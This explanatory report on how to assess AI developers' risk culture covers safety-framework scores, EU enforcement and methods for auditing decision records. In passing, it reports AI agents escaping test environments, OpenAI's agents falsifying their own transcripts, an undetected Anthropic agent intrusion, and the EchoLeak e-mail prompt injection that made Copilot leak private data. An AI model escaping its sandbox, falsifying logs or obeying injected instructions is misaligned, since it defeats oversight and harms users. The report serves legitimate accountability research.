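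The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest for governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Risk committees and internal auditors are long established in other industries, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research.

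On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower, and even the higher scores are weak evidence of culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA got the highest score, 75 per cent, for promising to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50 per cent for mandatory security training, and xAI got the same for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

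Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not their conduct. They acknowledge that this would underrate a company with good habits but a thin document and overrate one that broke its promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation, despite a commitment to share test results. The scores also involve judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

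Some of the scores are now out of date because the study does not cover Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy or Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision. For Anthropic, the study used version 2.2, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Meta and xAI had also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these could still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

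### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The institute's Summer 2026 index covers conduct as well as documents, using evidence up to 3 June. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Meta got a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. Anthropic had risen slightly since the previous edition and OpenAI had fallen.

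Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The policies explained how to report a concern better than they explained what happens next, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest case was Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

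The reviewers disagreed about companies with no reported whistleblower cases, such as DeepSeek. Some counted the lack of cases in a company's favour, and others thought there was little to evaluate. The second view is safer, because outsiders cannot know whether complaints at those companies would become public. The Future of Life Institute warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Its evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the dismissals at OpenAI.

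### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first major case concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. It sent each company two requests and had their answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. It wants to know how many incidents took place, which of them affected European companies, and how each developer has changed its risk assessments since. The last question is the most useful for judging culture because the answer can show whether an incident changed later decisions.

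Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the law does not cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts some research, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites legal experts who think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the case argued more broadly to Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

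The official's position would let the Commission act on real harm, but it would not cover the period when early warnings usually arrive. If OpenAI had stopped its tests in June, the law might never have applied to what its agents had done by then. The Code goes further, because its signatories, including both companies, recognise that they should assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, but it would be awkward for a signatory to argue that it wasn't expected to assess those tests.

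### The charge that the rules produce only paperwork

The reviewers for the Summer 2026 index welcomed the new laws but warned that they would matter only if authorities enforced them rigorously and did not treat them as "box-ticking exercises". Their concern is reasonable because companies can meet several of the duties with documents alone. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies, recommends an "evidence file" of evaluations, approvals and support for public statements. A legal department could assemble one without engineers changing how they work, although the guide also suggests simulating an incident to see whether staff reach the right people in time.

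The penalties could make companies' frameworks vaguer. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and California's law has a similar provision. Suppose one company promises to stop testing within an hour if an agent reaches the internet, while another promises to take appropriate steps. If both take a day to stop, only the first has clearly broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but see that as part of the accountability frameworks should provide. Unless regulators also penalise vagueness, careful companies will learn to put less in their frameworks.

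The Code's introductory principles offer a partial reply. The detail in a company's records should be proportionate to the risk, and the company need not repeat assessments that are still sound. The Code also argues that companies must track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because that information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident. The loss of Boeing's factory video suggests that this argument is strong for incident records. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report one.

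The reply is less convincing about culture, since a company can preserve all its messages and still ignore the warnings in them. State lawmakers seem to have recognised this limit. In the findings of both laws, including those that the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, they accept that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care".

Much will depend on what regulators ask to see. The AI Office could ask at short notice for the original messages and minutes behind a few key decisions, instead of a summary compiled by the company. A company that argues about risk and writes down the outcome as it goes could respond within days.

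## How to test whether a set of records reflects practice

If a regulator asks a company for records of its key decisions, the company has an incentive to send its best examples. The regulator will learn more by choosing the decisions itself and comparing the records with evidence that the people who wrote them did not control. An internal auditor or a board member can do the same, provided they can see original files and talk to staff without a manager in the room.

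### Tracing decisions picked at random

The auditor first needs a complete list of decisions. It should come from systems that people can't avoid using, not from the decision log, which will be missing any decision that nobody logged. At an AI company, these systems would include the records of when each model version first reached customers and when each large training run started. The auditor then picks decisions from the list with a random number generator.

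A fairly small sample is enough to find common failures. Suppose staff skipped a required test before one launch in ten. A random sample of 10 launches has about a 35 per cent chance of missing every case, but a sample of 30 has only a 4 per cent chance. If the failure were rarer, say one launch in a hundred, a sample of 30 would miss it about three times in four. The auditor should therefore add a few of the riskiest decisions and report on them separately, since they aren't typical.

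For each decision, the auditor searches messages and drafts as well as the log to find out which test results existed, who had received them and whether anyone wanted a different outcome. They then check what staff did after the decision. If someone promised extra tests by 16 May, the auditor looks for the output of those tests in the computing system rather than relying on a tick beside the action.

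These are invented results for 30 launches.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The log has an entry for the launch | 29 of 30 |
| The test results existed before the decision | 24 of 30 |
| Someone objected, according to the log or messages | 12 of 30 |
| The log includes the objection | 7 of 12 |
| The decision changed after the objection | 4 of 12 |
| Staff carried out the change on time | 3 of 4 |

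The five objections missing from the log are much more informative than the 29 entries, which a summary for the board would probably put first. The auditor should ask the people who raised those objections what happened next. The six launches with late test results are also serious, because those results can't have influenced the decision.

Tracing decisions is slow. If each trace takes an auditor two days, 30 traces will take two auditors six weeks. A board that can't spare auditors for that long would do better to trace ten decisions properly than to check 300 log entries for blank fields.

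### Working back from known incidents

The auditor should also start from things that went wrong and read the records from the months before. If staff knew about the danger but didn't record it, the records are a poor guide to what people were worried about. If they did record it, the auditor can find out who read the entry and what they did. Sometimes nobody had noticed the danger, which points to weak testing or monitoring more than to poor record-keeping.

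Hindsight makes this exercise look more conclusive than it is. A log that lists every conceivable risk will seem to contain a warning of every incident, so the auditor also needs to read entries from uneventful launches. Suppose staff raised a concern about monitoring before eight of ten incidents. If they also raised it before 70 of 100 launches that went well, the concern was close to routine and gave managers little warning. If they raised it before only 10 of those 100, managers had a useful warning and didn't act on it. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which launches went badly would read both sets of entries and mark the worrying ones.

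### Comparing dates and memories

Most computer files record when they were created and last changed, and many document systems keep every version. An auditor can compare these dates with the calendar of meetings. A risk assessment created two days after a meeting can't have informed the decision made there. A 90-page paper that reached directors 20 minutes before they voted probably didn't inform their vote either. Earlier drafts of the minutes can show whether anyone softened an objection before the chair signed the final version.

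An odd date justifies further questions but doesn't prove dishonesty, because moving files to a new system can reset their dates and secretaries normally write up minutes after the meeting. People can change dates on their own computers, so the recipients' copies of an e-mail are safer evidence than the sender's. When AI agents write the records, the auditor needs a second log that the agents can't edit, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

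Interviews work best before anyone has reread the documents. The auditor can ask five people who attended the same meeting, one at a time, what the main disagreement was. If four of them remember an argument about safeguards and the minutes read "the committee noted the report", the minutes are a poor record of disagreement. Memories are unreliable too, and someone who lost an argument may remember it as fiercer than it was. Messages sent just after the meeting can often show which account is more accurate.

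### How much a record should change an auditor's mind

A record is strong evidence of a sound risk culture only if companies whose risk culture is merely formal seldom have such a record. In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, 100 have a sound culture and 100 have a merely formal one. An auditor who knows nothing else about a company in this group should give even odds that its culture is sound.

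| Record | Sound companies that have it | Merely formal companies that have it | Chance that a company with this record is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete decision log | 95 | 80 | 95 ÷ (95 + 80) = 54% |
| Record of launches delayed after objections | 60 | 10 | 60 ÷ (60 + 10) = 86% |

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's records reflect its practice. A complete log barely changes that estimate, because most companies that manage risk only on paper have one too. A delayed launch is stronger evidence, because delays cost money and annoy people, and few of those companies accept them.

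The auditor can do the same calculation from any starting point by using odds. Under Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two frequencies, which for the delayed launches is 60 to 10, or 6. If only one company in five is sound, the starting odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or a 60 per cent chance that the company is sound. An auditor with good reason to be suspicious therefore needs more than one record of this kind.

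Asking for the log is still useful, because a missing or incomplete one is informative. Only 5 of the sound companies lack a complete log, compared with 20 of the formal ones, so the chance that a company without one is sound falls to 20 per cent. A company with no record of delayed launches has a 31 per cent chance of being sound. This is a weaker warning because some careful companies may not have needed to delay anything.

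An auditor who uses this method and counts five years of complete logs as five separate pieces of evidence would raise the estimated chance that the records reflect practice from 50 to 70 per cent. That is too high if one compliance department fills in the log every year, because the later logs then add almost nothing to the first. Interviews, computer records and customers' complaints add more because they come from people with different reasons to be accurate or inaccurate.

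Nobody has measured these frequencies for real AI companies. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes auditors estimate how often a company with bad habits would have the same document. Two auditors who disagree about a company may find that they disagree about this estimate.

### Whether staff surveys predict accidents

Surveys are the most common alternative to reading records, and researchers have tested them much more thoroughly. They usually measure safety climate, which is how far employees think their workplace's policies and practices put safety first. Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, combined the results of 120 samples covering 81,213 people in industries such as construction, health care and transport. Safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. A better climate went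 with fewer accidents and injuries, but accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in them.

Accidents may also cause poor survey results, rather than the other way round. After a bad accident, employees may reasonably conclude that their managers don't care about safety, and a survey the following month will find a poor climate. The survey would match the accident record without having predicted the accident. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

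Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether safety climate, as measured by surveys, or injuries came first. For whole work groups and organisations, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate. Past injuries therefore predicted survey results slightly better than survey results predicted future injuries. Both figures come from about ten studies, and the results varied so widely that in some workplaces climate may not predict injuries at all.

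Other studies disagree about the size of this problem. Jiang and colleagues analysed data from individual employees and found a weaker link where researchers had measured climate first. The difference was about 0.13, nearly as large as the average correlation. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite, but Beus and colleagues point out that Clarke's study mixed individual and group results. The safest reading is that surveys have some predictive value, but a survey taken after an incident is weak evidence of the culture before it.

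How well a safety survey predicts injuries depends on its questions. Employees' views of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Their views of safety procedures had no reliable link with later injuries, although only four studies tested this. Including questions about the job's dangers inflated the link between survey results and past injuries, because a roofer can have an excellent employer and still work at a height. Predictions also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a board shouldn't rely on a survey from two years ago.

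The accident figures are also doubtful. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A punitive workplace could therefore have poor survey results but few reported injuries, which would make surveys look less accurate than they are. Surveys are probably most useful to auditors for choosing which teams to examine first.

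### Guidance for internal auditors

Internal auditors in banking have the most experience of examining risk culture. *Risk Culture Auditing* (Sikiaridi and Kiffer, 2024), a paper for the European confederation of internal auditors' institutes, suggests comparing minutes and decision-making processes with interviews of senior managers. Auditors can also sit in silently on meetings, study past incidents and look at how managers responded to earlier recommendations. The paper does not cover picking decisions at random or checking file dates, so an auditor who follows it would need to add both.

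Sikiaridi and Kiffer hold that nobody can measure risk culture in absolute terms. They say that findings about it are hard to prove, that managers tend to dispute them, and that it can be hard to tell when a problem is fixed. Rating each department's culture makes the results clearer but can lead people to concentrate on the rating. Some auditors therefore take broad themes to the board and leave the rating out of their reports. Reporting the behaviour itself may be a better way to reduce disputes, because it is harder for a manager to dispute that five objections are missing from the log than to dispute a rating of "weak challenge".

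Arzadon, Du Preez and Sheedy (2021), in *Auditing Risk Culture*, warn auditors not to assume that even a single large division has a consistent culture, because culture forms among people who deal with each other regularly, often under one manager. A random sample of decisions from a whole company could easily include only two from its most troubled team. The auditor can avoid this by sampling each team separately, though this requires a larger sample. Arzadon and colleagues also want boards to keep several independent sources of information, since every reporting line has its own priorities and biases.

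From 15 December 2026, the IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) will set a minimum standard for how internal auditors assess controls related to behaviour. According to the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2025), it applies to any audit where behaviour affects the outcome, not just to separate reviews of culture. Under a draft of the IIA's accompanying *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025), auditors would keep evidence of whether the requirement applied and of their reasons for excluding any part of it. A board could then check its auditors' work by the same method of tracing, though auditors would also have more paperwork to complete.

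### What AI incident reports should contain

An auditor who starts from AI incidents needs more detailed reports than most outsiders can get. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which seldom include what an AI agent was told, what it wrote as it reasoned or which tools it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what developers should report at once and what they should keep for investigators.

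| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Logs with sensitive parts removed | Complete logs of inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| The system | The exact version of the model and system, and links to public documents | Training details and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools, such as a web browser | Which tools the agent had and what they let it do | What the agent did with each tool, and any errors |

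One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Copilot may have failed to recognise the instructions as hostile, or it may have recognised them and obeyed anyway. These two failures might need quite different fixes, but outsiders can't tell from the public information which one occurred.

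Keeping complete logs is expensive and puts users' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing everything for a short initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent was doing something risky, such as handling money. Under this approach, logs could be deleted before an incident is discovered. Anthropic took about seven months to find an intrusion by one of its agents, and a 30-day limit would have meant the evidence was gone by then.

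The list also mainly covers the agent and the system around it. A developer could supply everything on it without revealing which employee first saw the warning or who decided to continue. An auditor would also need those names and the date of detection to judge a risk culture.

### Formal structures that leave the work unchanged

All these methods assume that records have some connection with the work, but records often have none. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt certain departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they help. Since the official procedures often don't suit the work, staff do the job informally while the official structure stays in place for outsiders. Meyer and Rowan call this separation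 decoupling.

This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that most people in such organisations act in good faith, and that informal arrangements may even get the best work out of them. They expected decoupling to be strongest where outsiders can't easily judge the results, and gave research and development units as one example. The results of an AI company's safety work are also hard for outsiders to judge. A safety committee may exist mainly because investors and regulators expect one, while the important arguments happen in a chat group.

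Inspection can also become a ceremony, and outside bodies often prefer to accept credentials at face value. Auditors do best to follow decisions into the work itself, where a purely formal procedure leaves no trace, and to give little notice of which decisions they will examine. This causes some loss of trust. Meyer and Rowan observed that inspection lowers morale because it implies that people may not be competent or honest. Picking decisions at random helps a little, since nobody need feel singled out.

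### Rewarding what auditors can see

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is known for arguing that auditing changes the organisations it examines. Companies put their effort into what an auditor can check, and other good habits may suffer. *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, an 18-month study of British banks and insurers by Power, Ashby and Palermo, found signs of this. Consultants told one insurer that risk management was "very well embedded" in its business but that the company was not good at "writing it down". At another insurer, an interviewee complained that new documentation rules were making underwriters more cautious and damaging the company's existing culture.

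The firms agreed that regular contact between risk specialists and the business mattered, but none of them tried to measure it. Power and colleagues warn that regulators' demands for evidence can lead firms to produce more documents that give an "illusion" of a good risk culture.

Companies' complaints about paperwork deserve some scepticism, since regulated companies usually dislike it. But an auditor can reduce the extra paperwork by accepting whatever records the work already produces. If an engineer raised an objection in a chat message and a manager answered it there, the auditor should copy the exchange rather than ask someone to write a memo about it. This makes the audit slower and comparisons between companies harder, because every team keeps its records differently. It also favours teams that argue in writing over teams that argue well in person, so the auditor still has to attend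 some meetings.

### Gaming the indicators

People also change their behaviour, or their paperwork, once they know which indicators count. An airline told Power and colleagues that when its regulator asked for a particular safety measure, reports of that kind could suddenly rise because staff had misclassified events. Staff may do this without intending to deceive the regulator. Bonuses for low injury rates create a stronger temptation to distort the records, because workers can earn them by not reporting injuries.

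Even the record of delayed launches would lose much of its value if regulators announced that they treat delays as a sign of a sound culture. Some companies would schedule a launch a fortnight early and then postpone it "for safety". If the share of formal companies with such a record rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the chance that a company with the record is sound would fall from 86 to 60 per cent.

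A company that stages a delay will find it hard to make every detail convincing. The auditor can check whether the company had told customers the original date, whether staff used the extra time to deal with the objection, and whether the person who objected thinks the problem is fixed. Regulators can also change which indicators they examine each year and stop companies from tying executives' pay to any single one. But changing the indicators prevents comparison from one year to the next, and companies will complain, with some justification, that they don't know what the regulator expects. One solution is to keep a few indicators constant and vary the rest.

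### Lawsuits and candid minutes

An engineer's written objection is as useful to a lawyer suing the company as it is to an auditor. Directors and managers know this, and company lawyers commonly advise them to keep minutes short and factual. A committee might spend an hour arguing about a launch and record only that it "discussed the associated risks". It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody can see the minutes people would have written if they hadn't feared a lawsuit.

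Legal privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court. In the United States, a company can usually protect confidential discussions with its lawyers about legal advice. The protection covers what an employee told the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the other side can still ask the employee what happened. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals broader protection. If a hospital sends its analysis of an error to a specialist patient safety organisation, patients' lawyers generally can't obtain that analysis, though they can still get the medical records.

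Privilege for safety reviews at AI companies could work in a similar way. It would cover candid opinions about what went wrong, but not test results, dates, decisions or lists of corrective actions. Without that limit, a company could withhold any embarrassing document by sending it through a safety review.

Even a narrow privilege would deprive people whom the company has harmed of some of the best evidence that it ignored a warning. Showing a privileged document to an outsider also often ends the protection, which gives companies a reason to refuse auditors access. American banks have an exception that lets them show such documents to their supervisors without giving up the privilege against anyone else. AI companies would probably need a similar rule before they let outside evaluators read their frankest reviews. The evaluators could then publish how many objections they found and how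 managers answered them, without quoting anyone, though the public would have to trust their account.
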